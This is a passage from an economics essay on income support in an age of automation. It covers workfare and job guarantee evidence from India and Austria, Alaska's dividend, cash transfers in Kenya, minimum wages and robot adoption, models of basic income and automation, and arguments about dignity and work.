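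A later experiment tested what happens when the offer of work becomes more reliable. Andhra Pradesh introduced payment cards that checked workers' identity by fingerprint, which got wages to them sooner and reduced theft from the program. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) measures the effects across whole local labor markets, using a randomized rollout in 157 sub-districts of about 60,000 people each.

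The earnings of households in the scheme rose by 14%, and poverty fell by 26%. Only about 2 of those 14 percentage points came from the scheme itself, and the rest came from higher private wages and more private work. In a 2016 version of the study, private wages rose by 6.2%, reservation wages rose by a similar amount, and people spent 7.1% fewer days without work.

The 2016 version found no change in private employment, while later versions found an increase. Muralidharan and colleagues think employers' power over wages explains most of the pattern, as in the single-employer example. Employment grew more in villages where a few people owned most of the land, and the returns to land fell. Landowners also fiercely opposed the scheme when it began, according to Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings*. Extra spending by better-paid workers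 may also have helped, since the number of businesses outside farming grew quickly despite higher wages.

Reservation wages rose in this experiment, although they hardly moved in the studies of unemployment insurance or in the cash pilots. One likely reason is that everyone in these villages had the same alternative, so landowners could not hire someone without it. Rural laborers also often work by the day, so they can take a better alternative the next day. An employee with a monthly salary and a career to protect might respond less.

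### The new Indian law

India has since replaced the scheme. The president approved a new law in December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Reforming MGNREGA for Viksit Bharat* (2025), and it took effect on July 1, 2026. The law raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of work a year and keeps the unemployment allowance. The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA* reports that it also sets a floor wage of 300 rupees and shifts 40% of the cost to the states, some of which object.

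The old scheme was meant to create work wherever people asked for it. *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework* (Nair, 2026) describes a shift from that approach to one in which village councils use digital maps to find gaps in local infrastructure and plan projects. Better planning could address one common complaint about the old scheme. In July, *VB-G RAM G guarantees 125 days of rural employment* (IANS, 2026) quoted Rajasthan's chief minister, a member of the governing party, as saying it had produced temporary roads and unfinished water works. He also alleged fake job cards and late wages.

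But the wage floor depends on work being available to anyone who asks for it. If a state cannot pay its share, or has no project planned nearby, a promise of 125 days of work could support wages less than a reliable 100 days did.

### The Marienthal pilot

The best evidence from a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian town. A famous study in the early 1930s examined how mass unemployment affected residents of Marienthal, the town's old factory settlement. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service guaranteed a job to residents of the town who had been out of work for at least nine months.

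*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) describes how the job guarantee worked. After about eight weeks of training, participants got help finding an ordinary job, which the employment service subsidized for a year. Those who did not find one could join a new social enterprise that did gardening, childcare, carpentry and renovation. It paid the minimum under collective agreements, about €1,500 a month in 2020, which was less than half the town's average wage. People had to attend the training to keep their benefits, but they could refuse the job without penalty, though nobody did. Of the 112 people who became eligible, 80 found jobs, 45 of them at the social enterprise.

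Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. In February 2021, the average income was €1,280 a month for those who had started and €888 for those still waiting. They also surveyed both groups about benefits of work other than pay. The table shows the answers of about 43 people on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

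| Measure | Already in a guaranteed job | Still waiting | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benefits of work combined | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.1% |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Social contacts | 0.94 | 0.43 | 3% |
| Being active | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Sense of shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
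| Structure to the day | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |

The evidence is strongest for money and recognition. Participants also reported more structure to their days, but the sample was so small that this difference could be chance. The result for social contact is mixed, because a separate question about the number of contacts showed almost no difference. A year later, participants still scored higher on the combined measure than long-term unemployed people in similar towns (0.65 compared with 0.52), but only 30% of the people in those towns had answered the survey.

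Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points compared with a weighted average of similar towns, to under 1% of the working-age population. Total unemployment fell by about one point, so short-term unemployment could have risen by half a point. *Basic Income and Job Guarantee* (Kasy, 2025) reports a small increase, though it was within the normal variation between towns. If every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen by 1.5 points, which the study could have detected. The results rule out complete displacement but are consistent with the loss of one ordinary job for every three guaranteed ones.

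Kasy and Lehner found that people in their first nine months of unemployment got jobs faster in Gramatneusiedl than in the comparison towns. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people stopped looking for work because they knew they would soon qualify for the job guarantee.

The pilot was a weak test of whether a guarantee raises private pay. People had to be out of work for nine months before they could get a guaranteed job, so they could not move straight into one from a bad job. The guaranteed wage was also no higher than the minimum that collective agreements already set, so private employers had little reason to pay more.

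### What it would cost

The Marienthal pilot had a budget of €7.4 million, or €29,841 per participant a year, according to slides by Lehner (2023). Much of that money replaced benefits and training that the state would have paid for anyway, and the social enterprise earned some revenue. Kasy and Lehner's brief puts the net public cost at about €220 per participant a month. The 2026 version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, which a journal accepted in February, puts it at €237 and the rise in participants' income at €102. On the 2026 figures, the pilot was worth its cost if the gains in recognition, security and well-being were worth at least €135 a month per person.

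A larger program might cost more. The European Centre's *Simulating a Job Guarantee* estimated a net cost of €568 per person for employing Austria's long-term unemployed at €1,500 a month. The net cost would be higher in a country that pays long-term unemployed people little or nothing, because a guaranteed job would save less in benefits.

The main American proposal is far more generous. The resolution for a federal job guarantee that Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced on September 17, 2026 would pay at least $25 an hour for locally run jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Her office announced the reintroduction in *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026). An earlier summary from her office, *Federal Jobs Guarantee Resolution* (2024), traces the idea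 to Franklin Roosevelt's proposed right to a "useful and remunerative" job.

Workers in the control group of the OpenResearch trial earned $17.26 an hour on average, so a guaranteed job at $25 an hour would set a wage floor well above what many people now earn. In a statement that Capitol Releases carried, Senator Cory Booker said that nearly 40 million Americans earn less than $17 an hour. If all of them took full-time public jobs at $25, their wages would cost about $2 trillion a year. The actual cost would depend on how many employers raised pay to keep their staff and how many cut jobs that were not worth $25 an hour to them.

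Booker and Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman propose starting with pilots in places with high unemployment. According to PolicyRisk's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*, their bill would give grants to local and Tribal governments to offer jobs with a local wage floor, health insurance, paid leave and up to eight weeks of paid training. If people could move from a private job to a guaranteed one without a long wait, several pilots could show whether private employers raise pay, which a pilot in a single Austrian town could not.

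### Whether the work is worth doing

Critics also worry that officials would invent pointless tasks. In Marienthal, staff fitted jobs to each person's health, hours and experience, and participants proposed projects, including a furniture workshop, a bike trail and help for elderly residents. This required counselors, instructors and social workers for a few dozen people, and Kasy asks whether the program could work on a larger scale. He also lists forced work as a danger. If a guaranteed job replaced cash support, anyone who refused the job would get neither, so the guarantee would act as a work requirement.

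Supporters answer that plenty of useful work goes undone. Watson Coleman points to bridges in disrepair, aging water systems and families who cannot find childcare, and argues that local governments lack the money to hire people for these jobs. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Representative Greg Casar's office, describes a bill he introduced on August 7, 2026, that applies the same argument to mass unemployment caused by AI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, to pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, childcare and elder care. Care jobs are probably the safest, because many families may want a person to do them even if a machine could. Construction jobs would last only as long as robots remained expensive or unreliable.

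Cheap machines would also leave the public program with more people to employ. In the single-employer example, the guarantee cost nothing because the employer hired all 70 people at $15. If a machine could do one person's work for $14 an hour, the employer would hire none of them, and the program would have to pay all 70, for a total of $1,050 an hour.

The value the public gets for that money depends on what the work is worth. In the worked example, the effort, travel and lost time of a job cost a person $5 an hour, so a $15 public job leaves them $10 an hour better off. If a machine could do the same work for $8 an hour, the government in effect pays $7 an hour for that $10 gain, which is cheaper than giving the person $10 in cash. If the machine's cost falls to $3, the government in effect pays $12 for the same gain, and cash is cheaper. The job and the cash cost the government the same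 when the machine costs $5 an hour, which is what working costs the person.

Work is more of a burden to some people than to others. In Marienthal everyone accepted work for an average gain of €392 a month, less than €3 an hour for a full-time job, which suggests that they found working little burden or valued it for itself. For people like them, a guaranteed job could be better than cash even if a machine could do the work for almost nothing. But part of what they gained was recognition, and their town could use the work they did. Nobody has tested whether people would feel the same about a job that exists only to keep them employed.

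## What changes when everyone receives support

The Indian reforms raised private wages because nearly everyone in a village could take the same public job. In a cash pilot, employers can still hire people who do not receive the money. If everyone in a country received it, pay could rise because fewer people wanted to work, and recipients' spending could create jobs. But the taxes that fund the payments would cut take-home pay, and firms might buy machines to avoid paying higher wages.

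### From a pilot to a whole labor market

In the example town, 1,000 people work for $10 an hour. Each extra dollar of hourly take-home pay draws 100 more people into work, and each extra dollar in the hourly wage leads employers to cut 50 jobs. Suppose a basic income would lead 60 of the 1,000 to stop working at the current wage.

A pilot that pays one person in 20 would lead three people, or 6% of recipients, to stop working. Employers could replace them by raising pay about two cents. If everyone received the payment, 60 people would stop at first, and employers would have to compete for workers, raising the wage to $10.40. That would bring 40 people back, so the town would lose 20 jobs, rather than the 60 predicted by applying the pilot's 6% to everyone.

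The table adds the other effects one at a time. Take-home pay does not include the basic income itself.

| What happens | Wage | Take-home pay | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people stop working and pay does not change | $10.00 | $10.00 | 940 |
| Pay adjusts | $10.40 | $10.40 | 980 |
| Recipients' spending also leads employers to want 30 more workers | $10.60 | $10.60 | 1,000 |
| A tax of $0.90 an hour helps fund the payment | $11.20 | $10.30 | 970 |
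| The tax also cancels the extra spending | $11.00 | $10.10 | 950 |
| Machines are close substitutes, so employers cut 200 jobs per extra dollar | $10.50 | $9.60 | 900 |

In every row, the same 60 people stop working at first, but the town ends up losing between 0 and 100 jobs. Higher pay and extra spending limit the loss. A tax on wages makes it larger, because employers pay more while workers keep less. Cheap machines make it larger still and halve the pay rise.

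### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982 Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident, including children, from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. The dividend was $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015. Because nearly everyone receives it, there is no comparison group within the state. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) therefore compares Alaska with an average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, weighted to closely match Alaska's employment before the dividend.

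From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison states, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to +3.3. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, a rise of 17%. Most of the increase in part-time work seems to have come from married women. Some people probably moved from full-time to part-time work, but others who took part-time jobs may otherwise not have worked at all.

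Jones and Marinescu had expected some loss of employment. Studies of Swedish lottery winners imply that $140,000 in extra wealth lowers employment by 2 points. A lifetime of dividends is worth about $119,000 to an average household, so the income effect alone should have lowered employment by 1.7 points. Spending works in the other direction. If people spend half of a $1,495 dividend, 69% of that stays in the state and each $100,000 of spending creates 1.9 jobs, the gain is

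0.5 × 0.69 × 1.9 × 1,495 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0098

or about 1.0 point. The two effects together predict a fall of 0.7 points.

Jones and Marinescu think employment held up because people spent Alaska's dividend, which created jobs. But the confidence interval includes a fall of 1.7 percentage points, so the main result is also consistent with spending having created no jobs. They found that employment fell in industries that sell to other places and held steady in those that sell locally, as the spending explanation predicts, but the comparison states matched Alaska poorly on these measures. The match was also too poor for hourly earnings, so they could not establish whether the dividend raised pay.

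A basic income of $12,000 a year for each adult would give a couple about six times the average household dividend. By the same arithmetic, the income effect would lower employment by about 10 points and spending would add back about 6. This extrapolates far beyond the size of the dividend, and the OpenResearch trial found a loss of only 3.9 points from a temporary payment of $12,000 a year. The 6-point offset also depends on where the money comes from. Alaska funds its dividend from investments, without an equal tax on residents. A national payment funded by taxes would lose much of the offset, since taxpayers would have less to spend.

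### Cash in Kenya and Iran

The evidence on spending from western Kenya is much stronger. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. At its peak, the money equaled about 16% of a year's output in the villages that received it. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports what happened to recipients and their neighbors.

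The researchers randomly chose which villages would receive money. They also varied the share of villages that received it, two-thirds in some areas and one-third in others, which let them measure how money paid in one village affected nearby villages.

Recipients did not work less. A year and a half after the payments began, households that received nothing were spending 13% more, about the same gain as recipients. Most of the non-recipients' extra income came from wages. Their hourly pay rose by about a quarter, though with a wide margin of error, while their hours did not clearly change. Each dollar of cash raised local output by about $2.50, and prices rose by only 0.1% on average.

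Local businesses had plenty of room to serve more customers. The typical shop or workshop owner worked alone, and the average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who had been waiting for grain could grind more of it without hiring anyone. In addition, the money came from foreign donors, and the area was too small a part of Kenya for the central bank to respond by raising interest rates.

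In a rich country with few idle workers, more of the extra spending would go into higher prices or imports than in Kenya. Kenyan recipients also got a single sum, which gives people less reason to stop working than an income for life. If AI left many people without work, a rich country would have idle workers too, but businesses with cheap AI could meet new demand without hiring people, and much of the spending would then go to the owners of the machines.

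The Kenyan results also affect how to interpret pilots. If recipients' spending raises their neighbors' incomes, comparing recipients with those neighbors understates the cash's effect on the whole area. The large American pilots spread their money too thinly for this to matter much.

Iran made much larger payments than Alaska to most of its population. In December 2010 the government cut subsidies on energy and bread and began paying households a monthly sum, worth at first more than a quarter of the median household's income. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared households for whom the payment was a larger or smaller share of income, and found no overall fall in work. Because the study compares Iranians with each other, it cannot show how the program affected wages for everyone. Higher fuel and bread prices also offset part of the cash, and inflation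 eroded its value within a few years. A basic income that kept its value and did not come with higher prices would give people more reason to work less.

### How firms respond when people cost more

If a national payment raised wages, some employers would buy machines instead. Nobody has observed this after a basic income, but many researchers have studied what firms do when governments raise the legal minimum wage.

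*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses customs records to identify when American manufacturers began importing industrial robots between 1992 and 2021. A 10% higher minimum wage made a firm about 8% more likely to adopt robots. The estimate was 8.4% when the researchers compared firms in neighboring counties on either side of a state border to rule out other differences between states (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*). These percentages are relative to the usual adoption rate, so if one firm in 100 would have bought robots anyway, a 10% higher minimum wage raises that to about 1.08.

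The study did not measure what happened to jobs afterwards. Robert Seamans, one of its researchers, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the findings do not mean minimum wages are inherently harmful.

Lichtenberg also summarizes research from other countries. After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, medium-sized and large firms used more robots, although there was no clear effect across all firms. In Germany, which introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants with many manual workers in simple, routine jobs were the most likely to respond by adopting robots. Chinese firms also adopted more robots when minimum wages rose.

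Firms also respond with software. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* found that American workplaces spent between $10,328 and $66,808 more a year on information technology in the three years after a large rise in their state's minimum wage. Employment fell only slightly on average, but it fell more where employers had a stronger incentive to automate.

Grace Lordan and David Neumark found that when minimum wages were higher, low-skilled people were less likely to hold jobs that machines could do, and people in those jobs were more likely to become unemployed, according to Newsday's *Will higher wages lead more people to be replaced by robots*. Newsday adds that this could also mean that people in routine jobs change jobs more often when minimum wages are high. Axios' *Study: Higher minimum wages bring automation and job losses* reports that the data run from 1980 to 2015 and that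 the effects grew as robots improved.

In the example town, the basic income raises pay by 4% when nobody has to fund it. If firms responded as American manufacturers did to the minimum wage, the number adopting robots would be about 3% higher than usual. With the $0.90 tax and the extra spending, the wage rises by 12% and adoption by roughly 10%. These estimates may be too low for office work, because software is easier to install than an industrial robot. They also assume that a basic income raises pay, which is not true in every model.

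### A model in which basic income discourages robots

*Quantifying the Effects of Basic Income Programs in the Presence of Automation* (Hansak, 2023) models an American economy in which people decide whether to go to college, how hard to look for work and how many hours to work. Firms can hire a person or buy a robot, but robots can only do jobs that don't require a degree. The government replaces unemployment benefits with a basic income or a negative income tax, and pays for it with taxes on earnings.

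In the long run, a generous payment lowers investment in robots by up to about 10%, partly because fewer people go to college. A degree protects people from automation in this model, but the payment provides some of the same protection, and the taxes reduce the gain from a higher salary. With a negative income tax that guarantees 60% of median income, the share of people with a degree falls from 31% to 22.6%. More people then compete for jobs that robots could do. Firms fill those jobs more easily, and the price of what they make drops by nearly 8%, so each robot brings in less revenue.

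The payment also changes how much people gain from taking a job. Someone who has recently become unemployed loses up to about 80% of the pay from a new job to taxes and lost benefits under the existing system, but 65% under the negative income tax.

Pay for people without degrees falls in Hansak's model. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner argue that a basic income is unlikely to lower wages, because to do so it would have to worsen workers' alternatives or increase the number of people who want to work. The second happens in Hansak's model in the jobs that robots can do, because people move into them from the college track.

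Automation falls only slightly compared with the other changes. Under the 60% guarantee, robots do 34.4% of the jobs they can do, compared with 35% before, while the economy's total output falls by a fifth. Firms also buy about 8% more robots than usual when the reform begins, and investment takes years to drop below its old level.

The result depends heavily on how much people change their working hours when pay changes. Hansak's main version assumes that people work 0.7% more when pay rises 1%, holding their wealth constant. When he lowers this to 0.2%, firms automate more than before at most levels of the payment. A payment below about 30% of median income also leads to more robots, because it gives unemployed people less than the benefits it replaces.

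Hansak wrote before AI agents could do much office work. If machines can also do graduates' jobs, a degree no longer protects people from automation, and there is less reason to expect a basic income to move people toward automatable jobs.

### A model in which basic income makes no difference

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces people with AI keeps all the savings, but the people it lays off buy less from every firm in the market. Each firm therefore ignores most of the damage its layoffs do to sales, and they all automate more than they would if they decided together.

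Each of N firms chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves s, the wage minus the machine's cost, and reduces total spending on the firms' products by ℓ. The firm itself loses only ℓ ÷ N. Later tasks are harder to automate than earlier ones, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. The most profitable share is

share automated = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

If the firms chose together, they would count the whole loss and automate only (s − ℓ) ÷ k.

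Suppose seven firms pay people $20 a task and a machine does the same task for $6, so the saving s is $14. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, and people who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay elsewhere. Each layoff then costs the seven firms $7 in sales, and the firm that made the layoff loses $1 of that. With k at 20, each firm automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms had decided together, they would have automated 35%, and all seven would have made more profit.

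A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount no matter how much it automates, so firms still automate 65%. It could raise that share if higher sales attract new firms. With 14 firms, each would lose only 50 cents in sales per layoff and would automate 67.5%.

A tax on each automated task works because it changes a firm's decision about whether to automate. A tax of $6, the part of the loss that falls on the other six firms, brings the share down to 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that taxes on profits do not have this effect, because a firm that keeps a fixed percentage of its profit still wants the largest possible profit. They accept that an automation tax would require officials to measure how much each firm automates, which could be difficult.

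Support that goes only to people who lose their jobs works differently from a basic income. If laid-off workers recovered 65% of their pay instead of 30%, each layoff would cost the seven firms only $3.50 in sales. Each firm acting alone would automate slightly more, 67.5%, but the share the firms would choose together would rise to 52.5%. The gap between the two shares would narrow because each layoff would do less harm, even though there would be no fewer layoffs.

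The case for the tax depends on how much of the money stays in circulation. In the main model, the firms' owners spend none of their extra profit on the firms' products. If they spent some of it, the gap would shrink. If laid-off workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also note that their measure of welfare leaves out the benefit to consumers when AI makes products cheaper.

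### Why the models disagree

| | Hansak | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas |
|---|---|---|
| Do people choose whether to work? | Yes, and how much | No |
| What can machines do? | Jobs that do not require a degree | Any task, though some are harder than others |
| What does a basic income change for firms? | More people want the jobs that robots can do | Sales rise equally for every firm |
| Effect on automation | Higher at first, then slightly lower if the payment is generous | None, or slightly higher if new firms enter |
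| What would change the result? | People adjusting their hours less when pay changes | A payment that affects wages |

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, nobody can turn down a job because of a basic income, so the payment cannot raise wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a version in which wages fall as firms automate, but not one in which a basic income raises them. If the payment raised the wage in the example from $20 to $21, each firm would automate about 70% of its tasks instead of 65%. Their claim that a basic income leaves automation unchanged therefore holds only if it also leaves wages unchanged.

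How universal support affects wages depends partly on what the payment replaces. Cash on top of existing support gives people a reason to work less, which raises pay and makes machines more attractive to employers. A basic income that replaces benefits people lose when they take a job can bring more of them into low-paid work, which lowers pay and makes machines less attractive. Pilots mostly test cash on top of existing support, so they provide little evidence about the reform that Hansak models.

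How the support is funded also matters, because a tax on wages raises the cost of employing people relative to machines, while a tax on machines lowers it. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2025) finds that workers would want to fund a partial basic income by taxing capital more heavily than labor in the long run, but would prefer lower capital taxes while the economy is automating.

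The payment affects a firm's choice between a person and a machine only when the two cost nearly the same. In the example town, the payment raised pay from $10 to $10.40 an hour. With or without it, a firm would replace its workers if a machine cost $3 an hour and keep them if it cost $15. Only a machine that costs between $10 and $10.40 becomes worth buying because of the payment. The payment would therefore bring layoffs forward by the time it takes the machine's cost to fall through that range, which is about three weeks if the cost halves every year and about two years if it falls by only 2% a year.

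## What support does for dignity, in work and out of it

People defend basic income, work requirements and job guarantees in the name of dignity, but they mean different things by it. Dignity can mean being treated with respect at work, being able to refuse bad work, or having a recognized place in society. A policy can help with one of these and harm another. A work requirement that pushes someone into a steady job may give them a recognized place, but it also makes it harder to leave a boss who humiliates them.

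### What respect at work is worth

Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022), in *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, measured how much pay workers at Walmart, the largest employer in the United States, would trade for better treatment. They used Facebook advertisements aimed at Walmart employees to collect 10,211 surveys between November 2019 and April 2020. Respondents rated whether they could express themselves at work, whether they could rely on coworkers for help, whether their supervisor treated them with respect, and whether the supervisor treated everyone fairly.

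Each person then considered several imaginary job offers and said whether they would quit Walmart for them. Each offer had randomly chosen pay, close to the person's current wage, and randomly chosen treatment, commute, paid leave and other conditions. If a 10% raise and a more respectful supervisor persuade equally many people to quit, the respect is worth 10% of pay. Moving from the worst to the best rating on all four points was worth as much as a 20% raise, or about $2.70 an hour at the respondents' average wage of $13.54. A more typical difference between jobs, one standard deviation, was worth 6% to 8% of pay.

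The offers were hypothetical, and the sample had a larger share of white people and women than Walmart's workforce. But people who said they would leave could click on a link to real job advertisements, and they clicked more often when the offered wage was higher.

A higher wage floor could make treatment worse, as economists would expect in a perfectly competitive labor market, because an employer might recover the cost by demanding more effort or offering less convenient hours. Dube and colleagues tested this using Walmart's nationwide $11 minimum wage, which was in place at the time of the surveys. It affected more workers in low-wage states, with 27% of respondents in Louisiana earning exactly $11, compared with 9% in New Hampshire. Where the minimum affected more people, the lowest-paid workers earned more relative to their colleagues, and the researchers found no sign that their treatment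 or other conditions got worse. They could rule out a decline in conditions worth more than a fifth of the raise.

Treatment did not clearly improve either. It depended partly on the store, which explained about 31% of the differences in respondents' ratings. Walmart workers interviewed earlier complained more about arbitrary supervisors than about low pay, according to The American Prospect's review of a book based on those interviews.

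Workers who are free to leave could put pressure on those supervisors. In the survey, people in jobs with little respect were more willing to leave for higher pay, which gives employers a reason to treat staff well. But well-treated workers were more likely to use a better offer to ask for a raise. Dube and colleagues suggest that employers may offer too little respect partly to avoid such requests.

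Cash support could help workers insist on better treatment, but people who received it in the OpenResearch trial did not end up in better jobs. The recipients were a small minority in their local labor markets, so a supervisor had little reason to treat the whole staff better just because one employee could afford to quit.

### The power to say no

In the worked example, a person with unconditional support and a person under a work requirement would both take the job at $5 an hour. If they refuse it, the person with unconditional support still has $300 a week and the other has nothing. Some philosophers think this difference matters more than any effect on wages.

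In *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, Widerquist (2011) defines freedom as the real power to agree or refuse to work with other people. Everyone needs food, water and shelter, so whoever controls these can make others do almost anything. For most of human history, people could hunt and gather without anyone's permission. Today governments, businesses and individuals own the land, and someone without property has to work for someone who has it. The law leaves people without an alternative, though no particular employer is to blame. Widerquist concludes that the government owes everyone an unconditional income large enough to meet basic needs.

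The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs starts from a broader idea he calls real freedom, which is having the means to do whatever one might want to do. He argues that a just society would pay the highest unconditional income it can sustain. Widerquist objects that this income could be too small to live on. He also doubts anyone can show that cash gives people more real freedom than free services or a guaranteed job, which let them do other things they might want to do.

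A payment too small to live on can still help people refuse a bad job if they can find some work they like. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2018), in *Basic income and the freedom to lead a good life*, suggest a quarter of national income per person, which was about $1,100 a month in the United States in 2014. Someone who receives that much and needs $1,800 a month has to earn $700, or about 11 hours a week at $15 an hour. They can turn down any full-time job as long as they can find 11 hours of work they don't mind. If machines took over most of the pleasant part-time jobs, the person would have to accept whatever work was left, and only a payment of $1,800 would let them refuse it.

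Van Parijs and Vanderborght expect employers who cannot fill a bad job to automate it, make it more pleasant, or raise the pay. Cheaper machines make automation more likely. The people who refused the job are still better off than if they had been forced to take it, but anyone who wanted the job at the old wage loses it.

### Whether people who can work should have to

The most common moral objection to unconditional support is that people who can work should contribute. The standard example comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote in a footnote that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and should not receive public funds (quoted in *Why surfers should not matter*, 2023). The political theorist Stuart White calls this the exploitation objection, because an unconditional income lets some people live off the work of others.

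Van Parijs has replied that a government should not favor one idea of a good life over another, so it should treat people who choose leisure and people who choose work alike. Widerquist finds this reply too weak, because the objection is that workers have earned something and people who choose leisure have not, and nobody thinks a government should be neutral between thieves and their victims.

Widerquist instead argues that property owners violate the principle of reciprocity, because they ask everyone else to stay off their land but give nothing in return. On this view a basic income is compensation, and the people who receive it do their part by respecting other people's property. It is hard to say how much compensation owners owe. The land could not support today's population by hunting and gathering, so what people lost may be worth much less than a living income. Widerquist sets the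 amount by what a person needs in order to refuse work, but someone who believes in a duty to contribute may not accept that standard.

Another reply to the exploitation objection is that most income in rich countries comes from technology and capital left by earlier generations. In *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) argue that people now capture very unequal shares of this inheritance through their jobs, and that a basic income would distribute it more fairly. In *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, White agreed that the objection has little force against an income funded from natural resources and past wealth, but thought that these sources could not pay for an adequate one. Alaska's oil-funded dividend, for example, is far too small to live on. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, White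 judges that the inherited-wealth argument and two others together make a powerful reply, though there might still be other reasons of justice to attach conditions.

Some arguments for a basic income accept that people should contribute in return. Officials cannot easily tell who is unable to work and who is unwilling. Much useful work, such as raising children, is unpaid, and a rule that counts only paid jobs is biased against women. Van Parijs and Vanderborght think these points should persuade even believers in reciprocity to support a modest basic income. They add that a factory worker would still have a higher income than a surfer, because the worker would receive a wage on top of the payment.

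The exploitation objection is that recipients live off other people's work. It would weaken if machines produced more of an economy's output, because taxes on their owners could then pay for more of the support. It would still apply to work that people had to do, such as caring for someone with dementia.

### Whether work is worth doing for its own sake

*Post Work Socialism* (2022) contrasts two ideals of freedom. In an older socialist ideal, everyone willingly does their share of the necessary work. In the newer one, work is only a burden, and a basic income frees people from it. Defenders of the older ideal worry that a society built on the newer one would leave the remaining work to whoever did not opt out, and would overlook the good that work can do.

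Van Parijs and Vanderborght reply that people with a basic income would still have to do something useful for others to earn respect. The behavior of lottery winners supports this view. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) report that 85% to 89% of winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize in one of the American studies was $7.2 million. However, these people had worked before they won, so their choices don't show what someone who had never needed a job would do.

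### What jobs provide besides pay

In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

The psychologist Marie Jahoda, who helped study unemployment in Marienthal in the 1930s, developed the best-known explanation of why unemployment causes distress. People take jobs for the money, but a job also gives them a structure for the day, contact with others, status and identity, regular activity, and a part in some shared purpose. Jahoda thought that losing these five things caused most of the distress. The psychologist David Fryer argued that the main cause was lack of money, which prevents people from planning their lives.

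If Fryer is right, cash should remove most of the harm of unemployment, whereas a guaranteed job should do more if Jahoda is right. Participants in the recent Marienthal pilot did report more recognition as well as less financial strain. When Creed and Macintyre compared the two explanations among unemployed Australians, financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing. Status, daily structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. They surveyed people only once, so the links may not be causal.

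Losing a job can do serious harm even in a country with generous support. A Danish study of plant closures found that workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later. Plant closures are a good test because a worker's own poor health rarely causes one. Other research finds that unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, although they feel about as good from day to day because they spend more time on leisure.

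Most retired people do well without work, and about 70% go through retirement with little change in wellbeing. But 20% to 30% say they were forced to retire, for example by a layoff or poor health, and they fare worse than people who chose to, even after researchers adjust for health and income. Choice seems to matter for mothers too. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, behind even those who worked for the money and would have preferred to be at home. Unhappy people may be more likely to describe their situation as forced, so these comparisons could exaggerate the importance of choice.

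Choosing to stop work also has drawbacks. Studies comparing countries with different retirement rules find that early retirement worsens memory and other mental abilities. Older people who volunteer tend to have better health and a stronger sense of purpose. Even an hour a week is associated with some benefit, though healthier people may be more likely to volunteer in the first place.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income alone would fall far short, because it replaces a job's pay but none of its other benefits. But they left out the basic income trials, so their conclusion rests on people in quite different situations, such as unemployed people, who have usually lost both a job and an income against their will.

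### Wellbeing in the German trial

The German trial, which paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years, is the best evidence that cash can improve wellbeing in a rich country. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) compared recipients' answers with those of the control group in eight surveys, the last 18 months after the payments ended. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.31 moves someone from the median to above about 62% of people.

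| Measure | Average during the payments | 18 months after the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | +0.31 | About +0.3 |
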